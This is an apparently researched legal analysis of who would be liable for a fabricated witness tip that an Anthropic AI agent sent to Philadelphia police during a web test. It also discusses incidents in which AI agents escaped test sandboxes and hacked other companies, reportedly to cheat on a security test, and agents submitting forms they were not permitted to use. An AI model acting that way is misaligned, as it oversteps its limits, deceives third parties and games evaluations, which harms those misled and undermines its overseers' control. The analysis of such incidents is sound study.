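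The chance is smaller in a Pennsylvania court, but real. Since *Griffith v. United Air Lines* (1964), the state's judges have asked which state has the stronger connection to, and interest in, the disputed issue, rather than automatically applying the law of the place of injury. There would be a strong case for using Pennsylvania law to decide what counts as harm to the state's residents, but a judge could apply California law to decide whether a California developer may blame its software.

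Whether AB 316 applies may not matter much. Even without it, a Pennsylvania judge who treats software as a tool has little reason to accept that the agent acted independently of the company using it. An outside event breaks the chain of causation only if it was sufficiently unexpected, and an agent submitting a form that its instructions allowed hardly meets that test. AB 316 also wouldn't change Pennsylvania's rules on who can recover for which losses, and those rules are the bigger problem for the claimants below.

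### If the tip had got through

Suppose the tip passes the spam filter on 18 July. Two detectives spend 20 hours each looking for the witness and for the person the witness supposedly saw. They question a man who lives near the street and resembles a description in their file, then let him go. They also tell the victim's mother a witness has come forward, and in October have to tell her the witness never existed. The amounts below are invented but plausible.

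| Claimant | Loss | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The city | 40 detective hours at $60 an hour | $2,400 |
| The man questioned | One shift's pay ($200) and a lawyer ($1,500) | $1,700 |
| The victim's mother | Counselling | $600 |

The total is $4,700. Even a claimant with a strong case might struggle to find a lawyer for so little, unless a jury was likely to add a lot more for distress or harm to reputation.

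#### The city

Of the two alleged failures, the gap in the instructions would account for the city's whole loss, and slow detection for only part of it. If a careful developer would have checked the test within a week, and the detectives had spent ten hours on the tip by then, slow detection caused only the other 30 hours, or $1,800. Anthropic would add that the detectives were on salary, so the city's only extra spending was any overtime.

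The city would probably recover neither sum. American courts generally don't let a government charge a careless person for ordinary public services, reasoning that taxpayers fund those services and legislatures should decide on any exceptions. Pennsylvania's Commonwealth Court took this approach in *City of Pittsburgh v. Equitable Gas* (1986), when Pittsburgh tried to recover emergency-service costs from a gas company. Philadelphia lost a suit against gun manufacturers in 2002, when a federal appeals court found the connection between their conduct and the city's costs too remote. The link between the tip and the detectives' hours is much more direct, but the city would still be seeking the cost of routine police work.

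Suing for misrepresentation might not help. Fraud requires the speaker to have known the statement was false or been reckless about its truth, which again raises the question of whose state of mind counts. Pennsylvania also recognises negligent misrepresentation, which covers a speaker who should have known the statement was false. But the speaker must also have intended somebody to act on the statement, and Anthropic says the model was producing example content.

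A criminal court can order an offender to pay restitution only after a conviction, and on the reported facts nobody is likely to be convicted. Even with a conviction, it's uncertain whether the city could get restitution. The state Supreme Court held in *Commonwealth v. Veon* (2016) that a government agency wasn't a "victim" under the main restitution statute, section 1106 of the criminal code. The legislature then amended the definition to include affected agencies. But the statute still mainly covers personal injury and property that an offender took or made less valuable, and detectives' time doesn't fit either category well.

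Under Pennsylvania's law on terroristic threats, someone who forces an evacuation with a bomb threat must pay its costs, including the police response. The false-report offence has no equivalent provision, so a court would have some reason to think the legislature left those costs with the public. A judge imposing probation has more discretion and might order some payment as a condition.

#### The man questioned by mistake

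A false suggestion that someone was involved in a killing can be defamatory, meaning that it damages their reputation. But the tip didn't identify the man, so he would have to show that the police reasonably understood "someone matching the description" to mean him. The description came from the police's own file, and many other men might fit it equally well.

If he got past that, the only fault he would need to prove is negligence about whether the tip was true, because he is a private individual and not a public figure. He could therefore win without a court deciding what Haiku 4.5 knew. He would also need evidence that his reputation had suffered, perhaps from neighbours or an employer who learned that detectives had questioned him about a murder.

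Anthropic could then claim a privilege, a rule that protects certain statements even if they are false and damaging. In *Pawlowski v. Smorto* (1991), the Pennsylvania Superior Court gave absolute protection to statements that people make to persuade the authorities to bring criminal charges, even if the statements are malicious lies. In *Schanne v. Addis* (2015), the state Supreme Court denied this protection to a woman who had told a friend at a school about a teacher's alleged misconduct, because she had spoken before any proceeding began and without intending to start one.

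The speaker's intention therefore matters. If the model was only producing sample text, it wasn't trying to get anybody charged. That explanation helps Anthropic against an accusation of deceit, but it could deprive it of its strongest defence to a defamation claim. Anthropic might answer that the law should protect everything sent through a police tip form, since witnesses need to feel safe using it. That reason is weaker for software, because fear can't stop it from reporting.

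If Anthropic lacked absolute protection, it could rely on a conditional privilege for reports made in the public interest. Pennsylvania courts have said that malice or negligence can defeat this privilege, so the loose instructions would matter again. The time limit for a defamation suit is one year, which would normally end on 18 July 2027.

His other options are limited. Answering detectives' questions voluntarily isn't false imprisonment, and malicious prosecution requires someone to have started a case against him. He could sue in negligence for the $1,700, using *Dittman* to argue that financial loss alone is enough. But the court would have to find that the developer owed a duty to a man that neither the company nor its software had identified. Courts are also generally wary of claims that could make real witnesses liable for honest mistakes.

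#### The victim's family

The mother has one of the weakest claims, though perhaps the most sympathetic. Pennsylvania limits damages for negligently caused emotional distress, usually to people who suffered a physical impact, were in danger of one, or saw a close relative get hurt. The last category comes from *Sinn v. Burd* (1979), in which a mother saw a car hit her daughter. Here the killing took place before the tip, and the tip put nobody in physical danger.

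A claimant can also rely on a special relationship with the defendant, such as the one between doctor and patient. In *Toney v. Chester County Hospital* (2011), a woman sued after an ultrasound report left her unprepared for her son's severe disabilities. The state Supreme Court split evenly, which left in place a lower-court ruling that allowed her claim. Anthropic had no relationship with the mother of a murder victim in Philadelphia.

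The closest precedent is probably *Armstrong v. Paoli Memorial Hospital* (1993). A hospital phoned a woman to say that her husband had been in a serious accident, but the patient was another man with the same name. The Superior Court rejected her claim because the hospital owed her no prior duty of the kind required. She heard the false news directly from the hospital she was suing, while the mother in this example heard it from detectives who believed a false tip.

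A claim for deliberately or recklessly inflicting distress would require extreme and outrageous conduct. Inventing a witness to torment a grieving parent could well qualify, but leaving a gap in an automated test's instructions probably wouldn't, and the message was addressed to the police rather than the family. Pennsylvania also requires medical evidence of the distress, under a 1987 decision in a bereaved couple's case against a cemetery.

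In the Philadelphia case, the police haven't publicly identified the homicide, so the victim's relatives may not know that the tip was about their relative's death.

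## What did lawyers say about crimes by AI agents, and does it apply here?

No named lawyer, prosecutor or legal scholar seems to have published a view on who is criminally responsible for the Philadelphia tip. Most of the legal comment in 2026 was about AI models that broke into other organisations' computers during tests. Prosecutors would struggle to treat a model's state of mind as its developer's, a point from that debate that applies almost unchanged to the tip. The commentators who wanted companies held responsible for the hacking mostly relied on ideas about risk, which work better in a lawsuit than in a prosecution for a knowing lie.

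### The hacking incidents

OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were trying to cheat on a security test, according to Farrar (2026), in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Harvard Magazine). The law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) counts roughly 17,000 actions in under two days, and the Taiwanese journalist 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, counts about 1,200 agents. Nine days later, Anthropic disclosed that its models had got into three organisations' systems. Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026) attributes this to human error. Meta blamed a "misconfiguration" for letting a model reach the internet and hack another company, and Google has made a similar disclosure, according to Tucker (2026),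 in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Associated Press).

The law firm Lowenstein Sandler warned clients against grouping such incidents together, because the failures behind them differed. It noted that the OpenAI and Anthropic cases and a British government test all happened outside ordinary commercial use. The Philadelphia tip also came from a test, but that test was meant to run on live sites, which makes it closer to customers' everyday use of AI agents.

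### Breaking in and lying are different crimes

Most commentators had in mind the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a federal law from 1986. Its best-known provision punishes anyone who intentionally gets into a computer without permission, or goes beyond the permission they have, and obtains information. Alston & Bird (2026), another law firm, found no cases on criminal liability under the Act for autonomous hacking by AI agents. The British firm Mishcon de Reya thought that what OpenAI described would probably have broken the Act if a human had done it.

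A human who sent the Philadelphia tip would almost certainly not have broken the CFAA, because the police had opened the form to everyone. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court cleared a Georgia police sergeant of this offence. He had taken money to search a licence-plate database, but his job allowed him to use it, and a bad purpose didn't turn permitted access into hacking. A notice banning bots from the site probably wouldn't change this conclusion. Since 2022, Justice Department policy has been not to charge people merely for breaking a public website's terms of use.

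*Pulte Homes v. Laborers' International Union* (2011) is a closer precedent. A union had flooded a housebuilder with thousands of calls and emails. A federal appeals court held that this wasn't unauthorised access, since anyone could call or write to the company. But it let the housebuilder sue under another part of the Act, which covers intentionally causing damage by sending something to a computer, because the calls and emails had stopped staff from using their systems.

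A prosecutor could try to apply that provision to the tip. The Act defines damage to include impairing the "integrity" of data, and an invented sighting arguably corrupts the records of a homicide case. The argument is weak because one extra message leaves the existing records unchanged, and the provision requires that the sender intended the damage.

| | CFAA, main access offence | Pennsylvania false-report offence, § 4906(b)(2) |
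| --- | --- | --- |
| Conduct element | Getting into a computer without permission and obtaining information | Pretending to give police information about a crime |
| Mental element | Intending to get in without permission | Knowing that one has no information |
| Is it a crime if the system is open to everyone? | Usually not | Yes |
| Does it matter whether the message is true? | No | Yes |
| Maximum prison term, first offence | 1 year, or 5 in more serious cases | 1 year |

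In one respect the false-report offence is easier to prove than the access offence, because it requires only knowledge. Congress changed the access offence from "knowingly" to "intentionally" in 1986 so that people who got into someone else's files by mistake wouldn't be criminals.

But hacking leaves better evidence of what an agent was doing, because the agent has to get past a barrier. With the tip, the wrong was entirely in what Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote, so a case would depend more on what the model, or somebody behind it, knew.

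### Whose state of mind?

Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, told Tucker that nothing indicated the companies had directed their agents to enter other networks. He thought it would be "a pretty big stretch" to say they meant to hack anyone. If an agent had an intention of its own, he said, that would be "pretty hard to attribute to the companies". According to 葉, Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm testified that existing law makes it hard to hold anyone responsible for a cybercrime that no human intended.

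Their argument applies to the tip if we replace intention with knowledge. Suppose a court accepted that Haiku 4.5 knew it had seen nobody near the killing. Under Pennsylvania's rules on corporate crime, the court would still look to the board and senior managers, and nobody has suggested that they knew about the message.

Raj's argument is slightly weaker for the web test than for the hacking, though. OpenAI called its models' behaviour "unexpected" and "unprecedented". Anthropic couldn't say that about an agent contacting strangers, because it had told the agent to perform tasks on strangers' websites. It can only say it didn't expect this website and this message, which is probably enough of a defence to an offence that requires knowledge.

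Ryan Calo, co-director of the University of Washington's Tech Policy Lab, also doubted that a criminal case over the hacking would succeed. In Tech Policy Lab's *Legal gray area surrounds AI models launching cyberattacks, Co-Director says* (2026), he explained that a company would have to be at least reckless, which he described as being "substantially certain the crime would occur" and going ahead anyway. That description is too strict for recklessness in Pennsylvania, but it is about right for the false-report offence, which requires knowledge, because the state's code treats practical certainty as knowledge. Anthropic would clearly not meet this standard for liability, since random page selection made it very hard to be certain of any particular result.

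Michael Zweiback, a former cybercrime prosecutor in Los Angeles, was more open to the idea of criminal charges. He told Tucker that the Justice Department has laws it could use against a company that was "reckless in the way that it tests its AI agents". The CFAA's recklessness provision applies to someone who intentionally accesses a computer without permission and then recklessly causes damage, so it doesn't cover a company that tested its agents recklessly but never meant to enter the other network. Zweiback may have had other laws in mind.

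The nearest Pennsylvania equivalent for the tip is reckless endangerment, which requires conduct that may put someone in danger of death or serious injury. A vague sighting on a street that police already knew about hardly does that. A false report of a gunman at a particular house might, because it could send armed officers to the door. If the agent had sent that message, the recklessness argument against Anthropic's staff would have been stronger, but a prosecutor would still have had to show that one of them consciously ignored the danger.

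Zweiback also said that prosecutors would have to decide whether to "make an example" of a company whose agent caused substantial damage. Philadelphia's District Attorney has the same discretion, but this case involves a message in a spam folder rather than substantial damage.

Federal officials have given mixed signals. The FBI's director, Kash Patel, told Congress that the bureau should pursue people who create rogue models "with the intention to commit a criminal act", but shouldn't punish people who made something lawful that a criminal later altered. None of these tests involved the second situation, since the companies were running their own models. Attorney General Todd Blanche promised to investigate "anyone associated with AI" who breaks criminal law. Neither statement changes what a prosecutor must prove, and the false-report offence is a matter for Pennsylvania.

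### Tigers and dogs

Jack Nelson, deputy general counsel and security chief at the software company Ivanti, compared the developers to a tiger owner who leaves the cage unlocked. The owner didn't want the tiger to hurt anyone but knew that it could, and so is responsible for the missing lock. But Nelson told Tucker that he might not go so far as to call the models tigers without locks.

The comparison comes from the civil rule of strict liability for wild animals, but it can also work in criminal law for some crimes. In 2001, two large dogs that Marjorie Knoller was looking after killed a neighbour in the hallway of their San Francisco apartment building. A jury convicted her of second-degree murder, and the conviction stood after years of appeals and rehearings. Knoller hadn't wanted anybody to die, but the prosecution argued that she knew the dogs endangered human life and took the risk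 anyway, which is enough for that form of murder in California.

An AI developer could be in Knoller's position if its agent killed someone after clear warnings. That reasoning doesn't carry over to the false-report offence, which requires knowledge. Animal cases don't help on this point because animals don't make statements to the police.

The comparison to a tiger owner who leaves the cage unlocked fits the tip rather well as an argument for civil liability. Anthropic let an agent use live websites under rules that didn't stop it from submitting forms. But a tiger's owner pays for injuries, and the tip caused none.

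Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center have developed a more detailed animal comparison. They start from medieval English law, which treated dogs, foxes and wolves differently. They would classify AI systems by how dangerous the systems are and by whether a person or organisation can answer for them.

In their scheme, as Farrar describes it, a Pomeranian is a low-risk system with a clear owner, such as New York City's business chatbot. The chatbot told employers that they could take a share of their workers' tips, and the city would have to correct such mistakes and compensate anyone harmed. A pit bull is a dangerous system with an owner, such as software that ranks emergency-room patients, and needs closer regulation. A fox is a low-risk system that nobody owns, and a wolf is a dangerous one outside anyone's control.

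Haiku 4.5 had an obvious owner, so the choice is between the Pomeranian and the pit bull. That depends less on the model than on where it is working. An agent that makes up sample text on a shoe shop's contact page does no real harm, but the same agent on a police tip page could waste a week of a homicide squad's time. Because the test picked pages at random, Anthropic couldn't have known in advance which comparison would fit, which is a good reason to choose precautions for the worst page an agent might plausibly reach.

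The dog scheme covers regulation and compensation, not criminal guilt. Its categories also seem less certain than they first appear. Farrar presents the Hugging Face break-in as one version of a wolf scenario, but the agents look more like escaped pit bulls, because OpenAI was easy to identify and soon faced a lawsuit.

### Can design choices prove intent?

Some writers think existing law is enough. The programmer mortoray (2026) makes the most developed argument in *Why aren't AI companies being charged for hacking?*, rejecting the companies' claim that their models' hacking was an accident. A company chooses what material a model learns from, which answers training rewards, what tools the model has and how much of the internet it can reach. The companies had also advertised models that could analyse security, which includes finding ways to break in. mortoray argues that the companies intended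 the hacking because it followed foreseeably from these choices.

The argument is right that design can be evidence of intent. If a company trained a model on thousands of invented crime reports and rewarded it for fooling detectives, a jury could infer the company's intent without a written order. mortoray also fairly complains that companies keep the details of training private, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a company intended a model's behavior, though a prosecutor could demand those records.

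The step from "foreseeable" to "intended" is weak. A bar owner can foresee that some customers will drive home drunk without intending it. Foreseeability is mainly a civil-law test for negligence, but this argument is about criminal liability.

mortoray also argues that intent transfers, so that someone who tries to hack one computer and ends up in another still has the required intention. That works if the first attempt was criminal. A security tester who has permission to attack one network and strays into another by mistake had no criminal intention to transfer. The companies were testing models on targets they believed they were allowed to attack, so they would rely on the same reply.

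The argument from design partly applies to the tip. The design shows that Anthropic intended the agent to interact with live websites, and it is decent evidence that the company should have foreseen that the agent would invent content. It doesn't show that anyone knew the content would go to the police as a witness account.

Common Dreams' *If AI Commits a Crime, We Already Know Who to Charge* (2026) asks whether executives would adopt stronger safety measures if they faced prosecution whenever a system they created broke the law. They very likely would, but that is an argument about what the law should be. Executives could be automatically guilty only under a statute with no mental element, and the false-report offence includes a mental element. Automatic guilt would also be harsh here, since an executive could face a year in prison for a message they had never seen.

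### Arguments that belong in a civil court

Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University in Philadelphia, said in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) that courts "need not always pierce the black box to assign liability". She was discussing fault rather than criminal guilt. If a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can infer fault from that alone, without studying the software.

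A civil court could reason the same way about the tip. Careful tests don't send invented witness accounts to the police, so somebody was probably careless. A criminal jury would learn much less from the tip, because a company could have caused it either carelessly or knowingly.

Ketan Ramakrishnan, who co-wrote *Law-Following AI*, would make such lawsuits easier to win. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, he proposes that developers should owe a duty of care for financial and emotional harm when a model behaves in a way "closely analogous to serious human wrongdoing". He would also let a claimant go to a jury without further proof that the developer was careless when a model does something that closely resembles a crime.

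If detectives had acted on the tip, his proposals might have given the victim's mother a claim for distress, which Pennsylvania law now largely denies her. But the court would still have to decide how closely the model's conduct resembled a crime. If Haiku 4.5 was more like a person testing web forms than a hoaxer, Anthropic could argue the resemblance was superficial, and the court would face a milder version of the dispute about the model's state of mind.

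The actual lawsuits are also civil. The nonprofit LASST states in its complaint over the Hugging Face break-in that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). California has since sued over the same attack, and OpenAI replied that the case "appears to single out OpenAI" (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*). Hugging Face's chief executive has no plans to sue, according to the Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*.

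Victims of hacking can also sue under the CFAA, and Alston & Bird note that courts have begun to consider AI agents in such cases. A business usually needs at least $5,000 in losses to sue. Even if the CFAA had covered false tips, Philadelphia would have struggled to reach that figure.

Experts in WIRED's *The OpenAI and Anthropic AI Hacking Sprees* expected that only more litigation would settle how federal law treats AI agents. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI is an open legal question. The Philadelphia tip is unlikely to help settle that question, because so little harm followed that hardly anyone has a reason to bring a case.

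### Would a new offence reach the tip?

Mishcon de Reya see a possible gap in British law, which has no clear offence of recklessly or negligently releasing a system that can cause serious harm to computers. An article in Tech Policy Press proposes filling a similar gap by making it a crime for an AI company to fail to prevent harm. The proposal is modelled on British offences that punish a company when someone acting for it commits bribery, tax evasion or fraud, unless the company had reasonable procedures to prevent it. It goes further than those offences because prosecutors would not have to prove an underlying crime, only the harm and its connection to the company's systems.

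An offence based on harm is attractive mainly because it avoids the problem of what a model knows. But a false-report law punishes a lie even if nobody believes it. An offence that requires harm would not, so it would also fail to cover the Philadelphia tip, which did very little harm.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, have introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act, Graham (2026) reported on 1 October in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. Hawley had promoted the bill the day before at a Senate subcommittee hearing on rogue AI. The hearing also examined how the law could hold developers liable, according to LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*.

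The bill would amend the CFAA, and 葉 describes separate tests for two groups:

- **Operators** would be criminally and civilly liable if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause damage or loss through hacking.
- **Developers** would be liable if they lacked reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or should have known, that their agent was capable of it.

The Justice Department and state attorneys general could bring cases, and Murphy said that executives might go to prison.

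As 葉 words it, the operator test depends on whether the agent was reckless. If the statute worked that way, a court would have to decide whether software can consciously ignore a risk, a question the bill ought to avoid. It would make more sense to ask whether the operator was reckless. The developer test is clearer and much stricter than present law, because "should have known" is a negligence standard.

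On this description, the bill wouldn't cover the tip, because submitting a public form isn't hacking. Anthropic would otherwise fall into both groups, since it was both the developer and the operator. The bill would be more relevant to other incidents in Anthropic's October report, such as the one in which a model exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server. Even if the bill did cover the tip, it couldn't apply to a criminal case about events in July, because the US Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws. It's also uncertain whether the bill will pass, since Hawley's call for new AI rules puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

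Pennsylvania could copy the developer test for false reports. A company would then commit a crime if it should have known that its agents might lie to the police and lacked reasonable safeguards against it. Anthropic would struggle to defend itself under such a law because its instructions did not rule out form submissions. But the law would also treat developers more severely than human witnesses, who commit no crime when they carelessly give police wrong information. Legislators could defend the difference by arguing that a careless developer could send thousands of bad tips overnight instead of the single tip a careless witness sends.

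## Did Anthropic have to tell anyone, and what can regulators do?

Anthropic probably had no legal duty to tell the Philadelphia police about the tip, let alone within nine days of finding it. Pennsylvania doesn't generally require people to correct false information they have given the police, and the new laws on reporting AI incidents mostly cover deaths, injuries and possible catastrophes. Several regulators are looking into AI developers, but mainly because of the hacking incidents.

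### Was it a crime to stay silent after 28 September?

The false-report statute doesn't mention failing to correct a report, so under section 301 a prosecutor would need to find a duty to speak in some other law.

That duty could come from civil law. In *Commonwealth v. Pestinikas* (1992), a couple had agreed to feed and look after a 92-year-old man, who starved to death. The Superior Court upheld their convictions for third-degree murder, holding that a contractual duty could be enough for criminal liability. Anthropic had no contract with the police, but a prosecutor could cite the negligence principle that people who discover they have created a danger must take reasonable care to stop it from hurting anyone. That principle mainly concerns physical harm, and a vague sighting in a tip file posed very little risk of it.

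Even if Anthropic had a duty to speak, the prosecutor would have to show that its silence amounted to "pretending" to give police information. The prosecutor could argue that Anthropic kept pretending for as long as it knowingly left a false tip in police records, but Pennsylvania treats an offence as continuing only if the legislature plainly meant it to, and nothing in the false-report statute suggests that. If the offence did continue until somebody corrected the lie, the five-year limit for bringing charges might never start for a hoaxer who kept quiet.

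The obstruction statute, Section 5101, doesn't apply either. It excludes a private person's failure to perform a legal duty, and other ways of avoiding compliance without "affirmative interference with governmental functions". Misprision, the federal crime of concealing a felony, requires a federal felony and an active step to hide it, but a false tip to city police is at most a state misdemeanor.

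A cover-up, however, could have been a crime. Section 4910 makes it a crime to destroy a record to keep it out of an investigation that one believes is under way. An employee who deleted the test transcript to keep it from homicide detectives would have risked prosecution, as would one who lied when the police asked about the tip.

The delay was lawful, but nine days is hard to defend. Anthropic said it told the police once its technical review was complete. According to Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, OpenAI had taken a similar approach after one of its agents breached Australia's Medicare statistics portal, waiting a month and then emailing a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and admitted it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its investigation.

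The same criticism applies to Anthropic, though its delay was much shorter. The police needed the time of the submission, the case page and a warning to ignore the tip, not an explanation of why the model had written it. All three should have been available on the first day. The police established that the tip was in a spam folder only after Anthropic contacted them. Until then, the company had no apparent way of knowing this, and as far as its staff knew, detectives could have been looking for the witness.

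### California's SB 53

Fischer and Presta find no federal law that clearly requires companies to report incidents in which AI agents escape their limits. The main American rules are state laws, and only California's was in force when Anthropic found the tip.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since 1 January 2026. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" involving one of its frontier models to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as a police force, within 24 hours. The attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer.

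The statute lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Two of them require death or bodily injury, and the tip injured nobody. One of these covers tampering with or stealing a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), and the other covers a developer losing control of a model.

Another kind is harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage. Even if detectives had spent a week on the tip, the losses would have been a few thousand dollars. The model's conduct must also be of a listed type, and lying to the police isn't one. The listed types include helping to make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack, and doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

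The remaining kind of incident doesn't require an injury. It occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count. If the Philadelphia model deceived anyone, it deceived the police, not its developer, and a made-up sighting is weak evidence of greater catastrophic risk.

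SB 53 may not apply to Claude Haiku 4.5. The statute defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and Haiku is Anthropic's name for its small models. The statute encourages but doesn't require developers to report incidents with models below that threshold.

It is odd that a developer doesn't have to tell anyone its agent sent this tip, when a person who sent it could go to prison. California had a decent reason to set the reporting threshold so high, since an emergency office that received every mistaken form submission might overlook an important report. But legislators could have added a narrower duty without much of that risk, such as requiring developers to notify any public body that has received false information from their agents. SB 53 reports normally go to a California office, so a developer could comply fully without telling the police department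 that received the tip.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 both take effect at the beginning of 2027, so neither applied to the tip. Fischer and Presta write that the two laws cut the reporting deadline to 72 hours but use essentially California's definition of a reportable incident, which no breakout so far has clearly met. Those breakouts included hacking other companies, so a message that landed in a spam folder is very unlikely to qualify.

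An earlier version of the RAISE Act, which New York's legislature passed in June 2025, came a little closer to covering a case like this. It would have applied to a frontier model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", but only where this was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, such as 100 deaths or serious injuries. A false tip would probably have counted as autonomous behavior but not as evidence of that risk.

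The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report a "serious incident" to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A serious incident must lead, directly or indirectly, to one of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
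- serious harm to property or the environment

The tip did none of these. If detectives had received it and questioned an innocent man, he might have complained about his rights, but EU law doesn't apply to a police interview in Philadelphia. The Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, although Fischer and Presta note that this guidance isn't binding. The tip wouldn't count as a breach anyway, because the agent used a form that was open to everyone.

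| Law | In force on 28 September 2026? | Deadline after discovery | Last day, if it had covered the tip |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 53 | Yes | 15 days | 13 October |
| California SB 53, imminent danger to life | Yes | 24 hours | 29 September |
| New York RAISE Act | No | 72 hours | 1 October |
| Illinois SB 315 | No | 72 hours | 1 October |
| EU AI Act | Yes | Without undue delay | No fixed date |

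Anthropic's notice on 7 October would have met California's ordinary deadline but missed New York's by six days. The American deadlines run from discovery, and a European developer can hardly report an incident it hasn't found, so such rules would not have shortened the 72 days in which nobody at Anthropic noticed the tip. They could even reward a company for checking its agents less often, unless the law also required it to monitor them.

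### "Not optional"

On 9 October, the day Anthropic published its report, the White House said that AI companies had to tell the government about such incidents. The statement came from the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that President Trump had set up at the end of September. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) includes the full statement, which says that AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm, and that this process "is not optional".

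Gold (2026) reports in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* that the visa applications prompted the statement by the task force's leaders. Curi and her colleagues report the Philadelphia tip separately. But the leaders referred to the "fraudulent use of government and other systems", which is broad enough to include a city police website. They also told Anthropic to be fully open with the organisations involved. "Fraudulent" is a strong word for these events, since the leaders didn't say who knew that anything was false.

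They also didn't cite a statute or, as Curi and colleagues point out, explain how the government would enforce the requirement or punish a company that ignored it. Federal officials can't create an offence or a fine without an act of Congress, a regulation made under one, or an enforceable contract.

The leaders relied on a "memorandum of understanding" with AI developers, almost certainly the accord that the White House unveiled on 29 September. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia signed it. At the launch, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The accord endorses outside audits and precautions against several dangers, including unintended actions by AI models. It is nonbinding, although Trump called it "morally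 binding" (Eastland, 2026, *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure*).

Anthropic had discovered the tip the day before the launch, so the accord was in place for eight days before the company told the police. The delay looks bad next to a promise of openness, but the promise wasn't legally binding, so a court couldn't penalise the company for breaking it. The explicit demand for immediate disclosure came only after Anthropic had told the police.

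The task force held its first formal meeting on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle advanced AI. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that new laws and rules weren't on the agenda. Emil Michael, a Pentagon undersecretary, took charge of building a system for companies to report breaches and other problems. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) mentions that the AI industry might also set up its own standards body.

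### A federal definition that fits the tip

The day after that meeting, the federal agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published voluntary guidance with a definition much closer to what happened in Philadelphia. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) describes a "control incident", in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise its operator's policies or controls. The policies can be "explicit or implicit", and the incident counts even if it affects no one outside the company. The guidance's examples include "unauthorized communications or interactions with external parties".

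Anthropic could argue that its agent was following instructions, because the company had told it to carry out example tasks and hadn't ruled out submitting forms. But nobody told the agent to pose as a witness, and a policy against lying to homicide detectives is surely implicit in any test. Whether one vague message is "significant" is more debatable. If it isn't, the tip might still be a "near-miss", the agencies' term for an event that created a foreseeable risk of a control incident.

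The guidance is mainly for highly capable agents doing long tasks with little supervision, which may not describe a small model trying out webpages. But it also recommends obvious precautions: developers should set clear bounds for an agent and, where possible, let it reach only a list of approved addresses. Anthropic's test instead used randomly selected websites. The guidance can't show what people expected of Anthropic in July, because it came out three months later, but someone suing over a future false tip could cite it as evidence of what reasonable care requires.

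Its reporting practices include coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information publicly. Anthropic did all three within about eleven days of finding the tip.

This incident makes a fairly strong case for reporting near-misses. Anthropic's agents had submitted a real visa application in May, two months before the tip. If someone had noticed and reported it, the obvious response would have been to block form submissions in every test on live websites. Slashdot's *Claude Sent Police a Fake Murder Tip* (2026), which quotes Anthropic's report at length, says the company saw models submit forms they shouldn't have in two public evaluations and during internal use. Each case looks minor alone, but together they point to a fault that a developer could fix.

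More candid incident reports expose a company to more legal risk. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, notes that a good report explains what failed and what engineers knew at the time, which is also what a plaintiff or prosecutor would want to know. Anthropic's report, for example, describes a gap in the company's instructions that a firm worried mainly about lawsuits might have left out.

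The White House seems to have accepted this argument. On 12 November, task force officials urged federal agencies to limit companies' regulatory liability for the next 12 months, and possibly longer, so that AI developers would report serious incidents. Eastland attributes this to an unnamed administration official and calls it a turnaround from October's warnings. The recommendation concerned policies on cyber incidents, so it may not cover an incident like the tip. It also wouldn't protect a company from Philadelphia's District Attorney, a state attorney general or a private lawsuit.

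### Which regulators are investigating, and what?

| Regulator | Company | Subject | Does it concern the tip? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Federal Trade Commission | Anthropic and OpenAI | Consumer protection, including safety incidents | Possibly |
| California attorney general | OpenAI | Hacking by its agents | No |
| European Commission | Anthropic and OpenAI | Agents that left test environments and hacked other systems | Not on the reported facts |

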